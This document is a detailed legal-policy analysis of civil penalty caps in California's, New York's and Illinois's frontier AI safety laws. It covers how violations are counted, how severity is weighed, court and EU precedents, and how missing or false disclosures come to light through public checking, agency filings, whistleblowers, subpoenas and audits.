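SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of a model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. The bill mainly covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, so their maximum penalties would have started above $10 million and $30 million. For a model with $1 billion in training compute costs, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

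The Attorney General could have sought these sums only for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that failed to publish its safety protocol would not have faced the percentage penalty if the failure caused no such harm or threat. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the developer to publish.

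In the parts of his veto message quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom objected to regulating models by their size and cost but did not criticise the penalties. He wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". These passages give little reason to think the percentage penalties caused the veto, although the penalties may have added to the industry's opposition.

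#### The three steps in SB 53's July draft

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, was also the author of SB 53. By early July 2025 it was a narrower bill that focused on transparency, with blanks in its penalty clause where the amounts should have been. Later that month he agreed with the Assembly committee on a scale based on what the developer knew and how much danger it had created:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe;
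- up to $100,000 for a knowing violation that created no such risk, or an unknowing one that did;
- up to $1 million for a knowing violation that did create such a risk, rising to $10 million for each later one.

The committee gave late publication of a required report as an example of a violation on the lowest step. On that step, a developer owed nothing for its first violation if it corrected the violation within 30 days of a notice from the Attorney General. Publishing a missing or late document counted as correction. A company that had forgotten to publish a transparency report could therefore wait for the notice, post the report and pay nothing, even if the model had been on sale for months.

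This scale tied the penalty more closely to blame and danger than the final law does, but the state would have had to prove more. The February dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows the difficulty. OpenAI knew what monitoring it had in place but disagreed with its critics about what its framework required. The draft did not define "knowingly", so it was unclear whether a developer that was wrong in that situation would have broken the law knowingly. If the state could not show a material risk, the cap would have been $10,000 for an unknowing violation, with a chance to correct the problem, and $100,000 for a knowing one.

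The scale's test of danger was whether a violation had created a material risk of a catastrophic risk, which the bill already defined as a foreseeable and material risk. It would have been hard to show that failing to publish a document met this test, so most disclosure failures would probably have stayed on the two lower steps.

#### One cap of $1 million

In September the committee published a second analysis under the same title, *SB 53* (2025). By then a single cap of $1 million per violation had replaced the scale. The committee listed the reduction from $10 million among 13 changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and made risk assessments of internal use confidential.

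Opponents wanted lower penalties. The final law lowered the cap for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations but raised it for ordinary disclosure failures, which are the most common kind. Under the July draft, a company that accidentally published a report late would have had a chance to correct the mistake before facing a penalty of at most $10,000. Under the final law, it has no right to correct the mistake first and faces up to $1 million. The cap for deliberately withholding a document, without creating a material risk, rose from $100,000 to $1 million. A judge still has to consider severity and may well order a small sum for an accident.

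The public record contains little explanation for the figure. In CalMatters' transcript of the 11 September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener lists "a penalty of $1 million per violation" among recent amendments without giving a reason. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the final amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked whether the bill would stifle innovation, Wiener called it "very light touch".

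Companies gave few reasons in the hearing either. The California Chamber of Commerce remained opposed unless the Legislature amended the bill further, and referred committee members to its letter. Three technology trade groups each agreed in a sentence or two. None of the four mentioned the penalty. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill. Dixon asked why the large platforms had not taken a position, and Wiener replied that he could not speak for them. The committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 1.

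#### New York's tenfold reduction

The original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, set much higher maximum penalties. Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026), a legal database's copy of that version, shows a maximum of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, depending on severity. These figures are 10 and 30 percent of $100 million, the compute cost above which both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act treated a model as large enough to regulate. New York's legislators may have converted California's percentages into fixed dollar amounts, though this is an inference from the arithmetic.

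The same ceiling applied to the original act's ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. A $30 million penalty is easier to defend for repeatedly releasing dangerous models than for repeatedly omitting a paragraph from a report, so the higher ceiling lost one of its better justifications when legislators removed the deployment ban in 2026.

According to Cooley, Governor Hochul set out her concerns about the original act in a memo when she signed it. The amendment that followed divided both maximum penalties by ten. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the reduction as bringing New York's penalties closer to those in SB 53, and suggests that the amendment as a whole may make it easier for developers to comply in several states. Matching California explains the $1 million cap for a first violation, but not why New York kept a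 cap three times as high for later ones, a ratio that goes back to the original act.

Illinois later adopted New York's amounts, so California, New York and Illinois now all use $1 million for a first violation. California reached that sum through private negotiation, and nobody at the public hearing tried to justify it.

### The case for a low fixed cap

Supporters of a low cap can argue first that it is predictable. A company's lawyers can tell the board the maximum penalty for one missing report without forecasting revenue or arguing about which subsidiaries to include, and insurers and investors can work it out the same way. The state also avoids spending the first months of a case disputing the developer's accounts.

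But under a cap per violation, a developer that breaks its framework every day for six months, or leaves five items out of a report, cannot predict its maximum penalty, because it does not know whether a court will find one violation or many. If predictability is the aim, legislators should also cap the total for related violations, as SB 1047 did for auditors and computing clusters. A penalty based on a percentage of turnover is fairly predictable too, since a company knows its own turnover. And too much certainty can weaken deterrence, because a developer with $20 billion in revenue may decide that it is worth paying $1 million to keep an embarrassing result out of a report.

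A stronger argument against a very high maximum is that it would be out of proportion to some violations. SB 53 applies to a report that leaves out the languages a model supports, an omission that hurts nobody, and a possible penalty of $600 million for that would look absurd. American courts can also reduce a penalty under the constitutional ban on excessive fines if it is grossly disproportionate to the offence, so a very high maximum might produce years of litigation and little money.

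This argument works for the mildest failures, but the same ceiling covers the worst ones. SB 53's four grounds for a penalty include lying to the public about catastrophic risk and concealing an incident in which people died. A ceiling low enough to look proportionate for a clerical mistake leaves the court able to order little when a company has concealed a death. A legislature that sets a single ceiling therefore has to make it high enough for the worst cases and trust the court to order much less for a missing list of languages. If it does not trust the court to do that, it can set separate ceilings for different failures.

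The political argument for a modest maximum penalty is that a severe one may get the bill vetoed, leaving no penalty at all. California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, and a year later the state enacted a law with a $1 million cap. New York's governor signed that state's act only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Legislators can also raise a low cap later, once they have seen how companies behave.

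The record only partly supports this. The lower cap was one of 13 concessions in California, so nobody can tell whether the bill would have failed without it. Trade groups still opposed the bill at the September hearing despite the lower cap. Both houses of New York's legislature passed the $10 million and $30 million ceilings, so the obstacle there was reaching agreement with the governor. Raising a cap later may also be difficult. The same companies will be involved, with more revenue to spend on lobbying, and a legislator who proposes an increase will probably need a scandal to justify it.

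### The case for a ceiling that grows with turnover

A turnover-based ceiling rises with a company's revenue. When revenue grows from $500 million to $20 billion, California's fixed cap falls from 0.2 percent of revenue to 0.005 percent with no change in the law, while the European ceiling stays at 3 percent. This matters because AI developers' revenue can multiply within a few years, and the richest companies often build the most capable models.

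Revenue is only a rough guide to danger, however. A young company may train a very capable model before it sells much, and a large retailer may train a weaker one. The European rule sets the maximum at no less than €15 million, so the Commission can impose a substantial fine even on a company with almost no sales. But the rule doesn't adjust for revenue from unrelated businesses. A developer inside a group that earns most of its money from advertising could face a maximum many times higher than an independent rival would for the same missing report.

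Supporters of turnover-based ceilings can answer that a ceiling allows a high penalty without requiring one, so the regulator can still charge both developers the same amount. They can also argue that deterring a group with large advertising profits takes a larger potential penalty, because a small one would barely affect it. I don't think either answer settles the matter, because a regulator that can charge up to several hundred million dollars has wide discretion, and companies will reasonably want to know how it will use that discretion.

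Legislators also have to specify which companies' turnover counts. The three state laws include affiliates' revenue in the threshold for a large developer, which makes it harder to avoid that classification by putting the AI business in a small subsidiary. A turnover-based penalty needs a similar rule because the company that trains the model may have little revenue of its own if another company in the group collects the subscription fees. To address a related problem, SB 1047 would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly responsible if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and the arrangement would prevent the state from recovering penalties.

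The best argument for a high maximum penalty is that some violations save the developer a lot of money. A $1 million penalty probably exceeds the cost of writing an ordinary transparency report, since much of the content comes from tests the developer has already run. Following a safety framework can cost far more. If a company has promised to delay a launch until it has better safeguards, and the delay would cost $50 million in sales, a $1 million cap gives it little financial reason to wait. The cap also gives a company little financial reason to avoid a false statement that protects a large contract. The developer's decision would also depend on the chance of getting caught and on what else it would lose, such as customers' trust.

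A high maximum penalty could leave the public with vaguer documents and the state with fewer promises to enforce. This risk is greater under these laws than under most because developers write their own frameworks. If breaking a promise can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a sensible lawyer will advise the company to promise less. The company might replace "we will not deploy the model until we have completed these tests" with "we will consider appropriate tests before deployment". California's requirement that frameworks describe how the developer "approaches" each subject would do little to prevent this. New York's requirement of more detail would help only if the regulator and the courts took it seriously.

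### Giving each failure its own ceiling

Most of these objections are to using one ceiling for very different failures. Legislators could keep a simple fixed sum where it works and use a share of turnover elsewhere. A daily charge suits a missing document because the developer can stop it at any time by publishing. New York's $1,000 a day is too low to matter to a large developer, but the rate could depend on revenue. A daily charge of 0.01 percent of annual turnover would be $50,000 for the company with $500 million and $2 million for the one with $20 billion. After a week, the larger company would owe $14 million.

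That may be too much for a report that lacks only a web address. A short correction period would deal with such cases, as long as it didn't let a developer sell a model for months before the period began, as the July draft of SB 53 did. The period could run from the launch date instead of the Attorney General's notice, and cover only missing details in a report otherwise published on time.

Legislators could set a maximum penalty of a few percent of turnover for false statements and concealed incidents. SB 53's good-faith exception already protects honest and reasonable statements, so the higher maximum would mostly threaten companies that lied or were careless about the truth. It would also give developers less reason to write vague frameworks than a high maximum for every broken promise would, because a company could avoid the higher penalty by being honest about what it did. The maximum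 for framework breaches could stay lower, unless a developer breaks a promise and then claims to have kept it.

If false statements and incomplete reports carry different maximum penalties, a developer accused of making a false statement will argue that it only published an incomplete report, and the Attorney General will argue the opposite, because the classification determines the maximum penalty. California's single cap avoids that dispute. It also makes the law easier to use for an attorney general's office that has never brought such a case, which may help in the first few years.

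## Counting violations and fixing the sum

The maximum penalty under a cap of $1 million per violation depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose a large frontier developer publishes its framework 90 days late. A court could find one violation, 90 violations, or one for each model that the framework should have covered. Counting by the day would raise the maximum ninetyfold, to $90 million. By comparison, the 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act cut New York's caps tenfold.

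### What one violation is

The three state laws leave open how to count violations. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the maximum "per violation" without defining the term. New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) sets one maximum for "a first violation" and another "per subsequent violation", but its penalty clause defines neither term. The Illinois General Assembly used almost the same words as New York.

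Legislators can specify the unit for counting violations. A children's data bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly (2025) proposed up to $2,500 "per affected child" for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one. For violations involving ownership statements, New York and Illinois set the penalty at $1,000 per day.

That daily charge gives developers in New York and Illinois a good argument against counting other violations by the day. Legislators set a daily penalty in one clause but not the other, and courts usually assume such a difference is deliberate. It would also be odd if a day's delay cost $1,000 for one document and up to $1 million for another.

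SB 53 sets no daily penalty, so the number of violations depends on the wording of its penalty clause. The clause penalizes failure to publish "a compliant document", in the singular, which suggests one violation per document, however long it is missing. On that reading, a report with five omissions is also one violation, because it is one non-compliant document.

The Attorney General can answer that the developer owes the document every day and therefore breaks the law every day. Without a daily count, the cap for a developer that is already late stays at $1 million whether it publishes next week or next year, though a judge can order more within that cap for a longer delay. Even so, counting violations by document fits the law's text better than counting them by day.

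Counting violations by model is hard to justify when a developer fails to publish a framework, because one framework covers all of its frontier models. It makes more sense for missing transparency reports, since each new model needs its own.

| Failure | Most natural unit | What the state might count instead |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, late or incomplete document | Each document | Each day or, for a framework, each model |
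| False statement | Each statement | Each publication or each recipient |
| Unreported incident | Each incident | Each day after the deadline |
| Framework breach | Each broken promise | Each model, occasion or day |
| No audit (Illinois only) | Each yearly audit | Each day |

Framework breaches are the hardest to count. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's alleged failure to put safeguards in place could be one breach, or one for every day its staff used the model internally. Counting each broken promise separately would give developers another reason to write vague frameworks, because a developer that lists ten specific safeguards and applies none could face ten violations, while a rival that made one general promise could face only one.

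### A worked example

A developer first passes $500 million in revenue in 2026, so California and New York require it to have a published framework from 1 January 2027. It publishes one on 1 April, 90 days late. In the meantime, it releases three frontier models without transparency reports. The table shows the maximum penalty in each state.

| How the court counts | Violations | California | New York, if "subsequent" requires an earlier judgment | New York, if it means any violation after the first |
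|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per document | 4 | $4 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| Framework counted once for each of the three models | 6 | $6 million | $6 million | $16 million |
| Framework counted daily | 93 | $93 million | $93 million | $277 million |

In California, counting violations by day instead of by document multiplies the maximum penalty by more than 23, while raising the per-violation cap from $1 million to $3 million would only triple it.

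A daily count would also burden companies with less revenue far more heavily. The $93 million maximum is almost 19 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but less than half of one percent for a company that takes in $20 billion. For the smaller company, it is also more than five times the European ceiling for a single infringement.

Failing to publish the same documents violates both states' laws, so the developer could face both maximum penalties. Neither state's penalty clause provides credit for a penalty paid in the other.

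Legislators could count violations by a unit between the document and the day, such as one violation for each full or partial 30-day period of delay. In the example, the late framework would count as three violations and the missing reports as another three, for a maximum penalty of $6 million in California. The developer would have a reason to publish before the next period began, and a short delay would not lead to an enormous penalty.

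### Whether "subsequent" requires an earlier judgment

In New York, counting by document gives a maximum of $4 million if a violation is "subsequent" only when a court has already found an earlier one, or $10 million if every violation after the first qualifies. Illinois's wording is ambiguous in the same way.

The higher figure fits the text better. "Subsequent" ordinarily means later, and New York's legislature used it to describe a violation, without mentioning a judgment, penalty or warning. A developer violates the act when it fails to publish, whether or not a court has ruled on the failure. The Attorney General could therefore prove all four violations in one lawsuit, order them by date and seek up to $3 million for each of the last three.

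Rising penalties are meant to deal with companies that ignored an earlier penalty, which is a reason not to apply the higher amounts to a developer that has never paid one or even received a letter. Courts also tend to read unclear penalty provisions narrowly.

The higher figure is also hard to apply. If the developer releases all three models on the same morning, none of the missing reports comes after the others. If a court also counts violations by the day, the second day of a delay becomes a "subsequent" violation, so the $1 million cap applies for only one day. This is how the table reaches $277 million. A court would probably not accept both readings together.

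It is also unclear whether the later violation has to be of the same kind. The clause contains no such condition, so a false statement could be "subsequent" to a late framework. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* refers to "repeat violations", which could mean doing the same thing again, but it is a summary of the bill.

If a violation counts as "subsequent" only after a judgment on an earlier one, a developer that settles its first case without admitting a violation still faces the lower cap for its next violation. An attorney general who wants to avoid this should require the developer to agree in the settlement that the case will count as a first violation.

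A legislature could avoid the dispute by defining a subsequent violation as one that begins after the developer receives written notice of an earlier violation. The developer would get fair warning, and the state would not have to wait years for a final judgment before the higher cap applied.

### Small sums and very many violations

California's Unfair Competition Law and False Advertising Law each allow penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Neither law defines a violation, so judges decide case by case what counts as one. The resulting penalties can far exceed $1 million, as in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022).

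Ethicon, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, made mesh implants for pelvic surgery. After a nine-week trial without a jury, the court found that the company's instructions and marketing had concealed serious risks from doctors and patients. It counted each deceptive communication separately and found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law. It set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of $343,993,750.

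The California Court of Appeal upheld this way of counting but reduced the penalty to $302,037,500. It removed the penalties for conversations with doctors and for company-sponsored meals and health fairs, because the state had no evidence of what Ethicon's representatives said on those occasions. These accounted for 33,565 violations, according to figures quoted by NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. The California Supreme Court declined to review the case in July 2022, as Johnson & Johnson (2022) noted in its petition to the US Supreme Court.

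#### How the courts chose the unit

Ethicon wanted the court to count violations by the day or to base the number on how many patients needed further surgery. In its supporting brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued for counting the consumers a company advertised to rather than the company's communications. The appeals court rejected Ethicon's argument, relying on three earlier California cases.

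In *Olson* (1979), an estate agent had placed misleading advertisements in newspapers. The court counted at least one violation for each publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it. It refused to limit the state to one violation per edition. It also refused to count every copy printed, because the *Los Angeles Times* alone could then have produced a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each law. In *Morse* (1993), the court counted every misleading letter that a lawyer had mailed to homeowners. In *JTH* (2013), the court allowed a count based on a percentage of audience and circulation figures for a tax company's advertisements.

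These courts tried to relate the number of violations to what the company stood to gain from its audience. Ethicon had aimed its material at surgeons and at patients with particular conditions, so the judges thought it reasonable to treat each communication as a separate chance to gain.

The state did not need to prove exactly how many brochures Ethicon had distributed. Its accountant estimated the number from how many the company's sales staff had ordered. The judges would have preferred an adjustment for unused brochures, but Ethicon could not say how many it had distributed and offered no better method. But Ethicon's poor records also helped it, because the trial court counted no violations for periods without adequate company data.

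#### What this means for AI developers

A court could not simply count violations of SB 53 the same way. At $1 million each, Ethicon's 275,195 violations would have carried a maximum penalty of more than $275 billion. Counting in very small units can work when the sum per violation is small, but violations of SB 53 need to be counted in larger units.

The Attorney General could instead use the Unfair Competition Law, since SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws. To exceed one $1 million penalty under SB 53, the state would need more than 400 violations at $2,500 each, or more than 800 at the $1,250 per violation that Ethicon paid.

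Suppose a developer emails 5,000 business customers a summary that falsely claims its model passed every risk test. Under SB 53, this is probably one false statement, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. If each email counts as a separate violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the maximum is $12.5 million. The False Advertising Law could add another $12.5 million if the summary is advertising, because one communication can violate both laws.

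A false claim on a public website is closer to the newspaper advertisements in *Olson*. The state could count at least one violation, but to count many more it would need evidence of who read the claim or responded to it. Download logs and sales records might provide that evidence.

Counting communications is much less useful for a missing document, because there is no communication to count. The Attorney General could try counting each customer who bought access to a model while its transparency report was missing. A developer would reply that most customers never read these reports, so its sales had little to do with the omission. The Attorney General could not even argue for counting customers if the missing document were a confidential summary, because only a state agency would have read it.

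### How a court decides what is severe

After counting the violations, the court sets the penalty for each. The three state laws direct it to consider "severity" but list no factors.

California judges could borrow the factors listed in the Unfair Competition Law: the nature and seriousness of the misconduct, the number of violations, the persistence, duration and wilfulness of the misconduct, and the defendant's assets, liabilities and net worth. Ethicon's misconduct had lasted 17 years, and the company had persisted despite calls for change from inside and outside. The trial judge also considered the parent company's net worth of $70.4 billion.

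A developer could argue that SB 53 does not let courts consider its wealth in this way, because the penalty depends on the severity "of the violation", and failing to publish a report is no more severe when the company is rich. The Attorney General could reply that a small penalty would not make a rich company comply. The developer's argument fits the text better. If legislators want courts to consider a company's resources, they should list those resources as a factor in the clause.

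Ethicon also argued that it deserved a lower penalty because it had vetted its warnings. The appeal judges thought the vetting counted against the company, since it suggested that Ethicon knew what it was leaving out. An AI developer faces a similar risk if it publishes a sentence in a transparency report that its safety staff have marked as misleading. A review that found no problem would help the developer, provided the staff had seen the relevant test results.

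When a developer fails to publish a document, a court would sensibly consider what information was missing, for how long, whether the developer withheld it deliberately, and whether anybody needed it at the time. Concealing a test result about biological weapons could justify the full $1 million penalty even if nobody ever misuses the model.

In the worked example, suppose the developer was late with its framework through an oversight, two of the three missing transparency reports contained nothing alarming, and it withheld the third to hide a failed safety test. A California court might order $50,000 for the framework, $100,000 for each of the two ordinary reports and $1 million for the third. These invented figures total $1.25 million, compared with a maximum of $4 million.

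Courts should not count the length of a delay twice. If a judge counts a 90-day delay as 90 violations, the total already reflects its length, so the judge should not also raise the daily penalty because the delay was long.

### Article 101 and the fine on X

Article 101 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission more guidance. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider made under a code of practice, and the fine must be proportionate and appropriate. The article does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. A signatory that kept its commitments can ask for a lower fine, but the Commission may count broken commitments against a provider.

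The European Commission weighed similar factors when it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million in December 2025 for breaching the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This was the first fine under the act, and all three breaches involved transparency. X's paid-for blue checkmark misled users, its public repository of advertisements was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers' access to data.

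Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the fine "proportionate". She said the Commission had based it on the nature of the infringements, their gravity in terms of affected users in the EU, and their duration, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Fines Musk's X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown*. The Commission found three breaches and treated the number of affected users as part of their gravity, whereas a California court might have used that number to multiply the violations, as in the case against Ethicon.

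The maximum penalty was a poor guide to the fine X received. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of turnover, twice the percentage in Article 101. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) describes the fine as lower than expected and reports that the Commission did not base it on the revenues of Musk's wider businesses. An AI developer in a large group might argue that its fine should also exclude its sister companies' revenues, although the facts and the law would differ.

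The Commission dealt with future delay separately from past breaches. It gave X 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to submit a plan for the other two breaches. If X did not comply, it risked periodic payments of up to 5 percent of its daily worldwide turnover, according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026). MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved an action plan from X in July 2026.

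State legislators could copy this arrangement. A court would treat the original failure as one violation, order the developer to publish, and penalize it for each day it disobeyed the order. The developer would know when the daily penalties began and how to stop them.

The fine on X may be overturned. Heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three challenges, filed on 16 February 2026 by X's companies, X.AI Holdings and Musk. X expects the litigation to set precedents on how the Commission calculates penalties. The case was still pending in late September, when the US Justice Department applied to support X's request that the EU's General Court annul the decision, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). In the meantime, AI companies can read the Commission's reasoning in the full 181-page decision, which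 it published in May, as MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026) reports.

### When a penalty is unconstitutional

The US and California constitutions prohibit excessive fines. The California Court of Appeal considered four factors in Ethicon's case: how blameworthy the company was, how the penalty compared with the harm, what penalties similar laws impose, and whether the company could pay.

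One factor favoured Ethicon, since a federal medical device law capped comparable civil penalties at $1 million, a small fraction of what California wanted. The judges still upheld the $302 million penalty because they found that Ethicon was highly blameworthy, the harm was severe, and the sum was less than half of one percent of its parent's net worth.

Appeal judges check whether a penalty is constitutional more closely than how the violations were counted. In California, they normally leave the count alone unless the trial judge clearly abused their discretion. They decide for themselves whether the total is excessive, but accept the trial judge's findings of fact unless those are clearly wrong.

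A company is also entitled to fair notice of the punishment it could face. Ethicon complained that its penalty was the largest of its kind. The judges replied that the maximum per violation had been public for decades, that courts had long had wide discretion over how to count violations, and that the company had known since 2012 that the state might hold it liable. An AI developer facing a daily count under SB 53 would have a stronger argument. The $1 million maximum is public, but the act is new and nothing in its text indicates that one late document could count as 90 violations.

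Ethicon also committed more violations because it repeatedly sent out deceptive material. A developer that forgets to publish a framework makes one mistake, which becomes many violations only because the court counts each day separately. If that developer has $500 million in revenue and its mistake hurt nobody, a $93 million penalty would probably be excessive. A company with $20 billion in revenue that deliberately withheld its framework would find the same penalty much harder to challenge.

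## Finding out that a document is missing or false

Before a court can count violations or set a penalty, somebody has to notice that a developer has broken the law. How hard this is depends on the violation. Anyone can go online and see that a framework is missing, but only the agency can see that a confidential summary never arrived. A false statement may look normal to everyone except the staff who ran the tests.

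| Failure | Who can notice it first | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Framework or transparency report not published | Anyone | Outsiders may not know whether the law covers the developer or the model |
| Required item left out | Anyone who compares the document with the statute | Redactions |
| Internal-use summary not filed | The agency and the developer's staff | The agency may not know that the developer made an assessment |
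| Incident not reported | Staff, victims and outside researchers | Confidentiality, or the developer's own ignorance |
| False statement | Staff, auditors and anyone else with the test results | The results are internal |
| Framework breach | Staff and auditors, sometimes the public | Vague promises and internal records |

### Public checking

Watchdogs and journalists need no special legal power to check developers' frameworks and transparency reports, because developers must publish them. Anyone can compare one published document with another, as the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework.

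The hard part is often showing that a document was due. Developers seldom disclose how much computing power they used to train a model, and private companies don't have to publish their revenue. California's legislators seem to have recognized this problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the act's definitions every year from 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, according to the text reproduced by AGORA, a database of AI laws.

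Changes to a framework are easy to miss because a developer does not have to keep the old version online. A watchdog that wants to show that the developer has removed a promise should save its own dated copies.

Redaction limits what outsiders can check. In *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen warned developers against redacting so much that a disclosure loses its value. But if a developer blacks out a test result and gives a plausible cybersecurity reason, readers can't tell whether the missing detail was dangerous to publish or only embarrassing.

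Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the California and Illinois agencies. The agencies must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so a report from the public could go unread.

### Filings with state agencies

The state agencies that receive internal-use summaries and incident reports can keep a list of developers and due dates and notice when a summary is late.

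Developers must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that sent nothing may have broken the law or may have made no assessment. To help tell which, the agency can read the developer's framework, which must describe how the developer assesses that risk. If the framework commits the developer to quarterly assessments and no summary arrives, the developer has failed either to file a summary or to follow its framework, and both are grounds for a penalty.

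In California, the Office of Emergency Services is the office that notices a missing filing, but only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and SB 53 does not require the office to tell the Attorney General. The act lets the office pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", but that clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. The Illinois General Assembly avoided part of this problem by requiring developers to send incident reports to the state agency and the Attorney General at the same time. A developer that chooses its own schedule for summaries must also inform both.

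New York moved in the other direction. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original bill would have given the state's Attorney General access to unredacted safety protocols, while under the final version developers report to the new office within the Department of Financial Services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department has broad rulemaking and enforcement authority. It could specify by rule what a summary must contain, which would make an incomplete one much easier to spot.

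The incident reporting forms in California and Illinois cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. An official can tell from this that something happened, but would have to request more information to check whether the account is accurate.

States could also stop receiving incident reports. California and Illinois may each designate a federal standard that developers can follow instead of the state's incident-reporting rules, and that standard need not require any report to the state. A developer that chose the federal standard and failed to meet it would violate state law, but state officials would depend on a federal agency to tell them about the failure.

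The agencies' annual reports will do little to expose a particular developer, because their information must be anonymised and aggregated. They also cover only incidents that officials have reviewed, so they omit concealed ones, and a total of zero could mean that nothing happened or that nobody reported. From 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a separate annual report on employee disclosures. If it showed many warnings from staff in a year when developers reported hardly any incidents, legislators would have reason to ask why.

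### Reports from employees

Employees are the most likely source of evidence that a published statement is false. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a concern, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. The second ground protects a safety researcher who reports that the company left a failed test out of its transparency report, even if the model is harmless.

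In California, the protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the filings. Illinois also covers disclosures to its agency. An employee outside the safety team, such as a lawyer who edited the report, has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

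Employees in California can sue a developer that retaliates against them for a disclosure. Once they show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to how the developer treated them, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated them the same way without it. The court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them. Sharing the reports may strengthen a later case. If a company repeats a public claim after its directors have read an employee's warning that it is wrong, the company will struggle to show that the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

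Connecticut has copied California's whistleblower protections, and its ban on retaliation has been in force since October 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A comparison of the three frontier laws by Cooley, another law firm, mentions such protections in California and Illinois but not in New York, where employees would have to rely on general labour law.

None of this helps if nobody comes forward. In a team of a dozen people, colleagues may guess who sent an anonymous report, and an employee who depends on the company for a salary and shares has a lot to lose. A drafting error in Illinois may add to the worry, because the exemption that protects employee reports from public-records requests refers to reports made under section 30, but the reporting rules are in section 20. The error is in the version the Senate sent to the House, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no House amendments.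 A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but an employee might prefer not to rely on that.

### Subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. The California and Illinois acts create no subpoena power, so an attorney general must use the office's general investigative powers, as California has done with OpenAI. The state can use a subpoena to obtain material that no other channel provides, including unredacted documents, raw test results, staff messages and records of how widely a company used a model internally.

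Investigators first need a reason to look, and then have to describe what they want. The developer can ask a court to narrow the demand, and can withhold communications with its lawyers. Test data and monitoring logs may no longer exist, because the five-year retention rule for unredacted documents does not cover them. A legislature could fix this with a small amendment requiring developers to keep the records behind each transparency report for the same five years.

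### The Illinois audit

The annual audit in Illinois brings an outside auditor into the company whether or not anyone suspects a violation. The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and redactions. It does not cover incident reports, which are in section 15, although the auditor would still examine how the developer follows the parts of its framework that deal with incidents.

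#### Who audits, and what they see

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the results. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards developed around company accounts, and nobody has settled what they require of an auditor checking a biological-weapons evaluation.

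The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking, copying and removal. These precautions are reasonable for details that could help someone build a weapon. If the developer applied them to all materials, the auditor would have few notes to support a finding that the developer disputes.

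#### What comes out, and when

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, the state of the developer's internal controls, the method and information used, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state.

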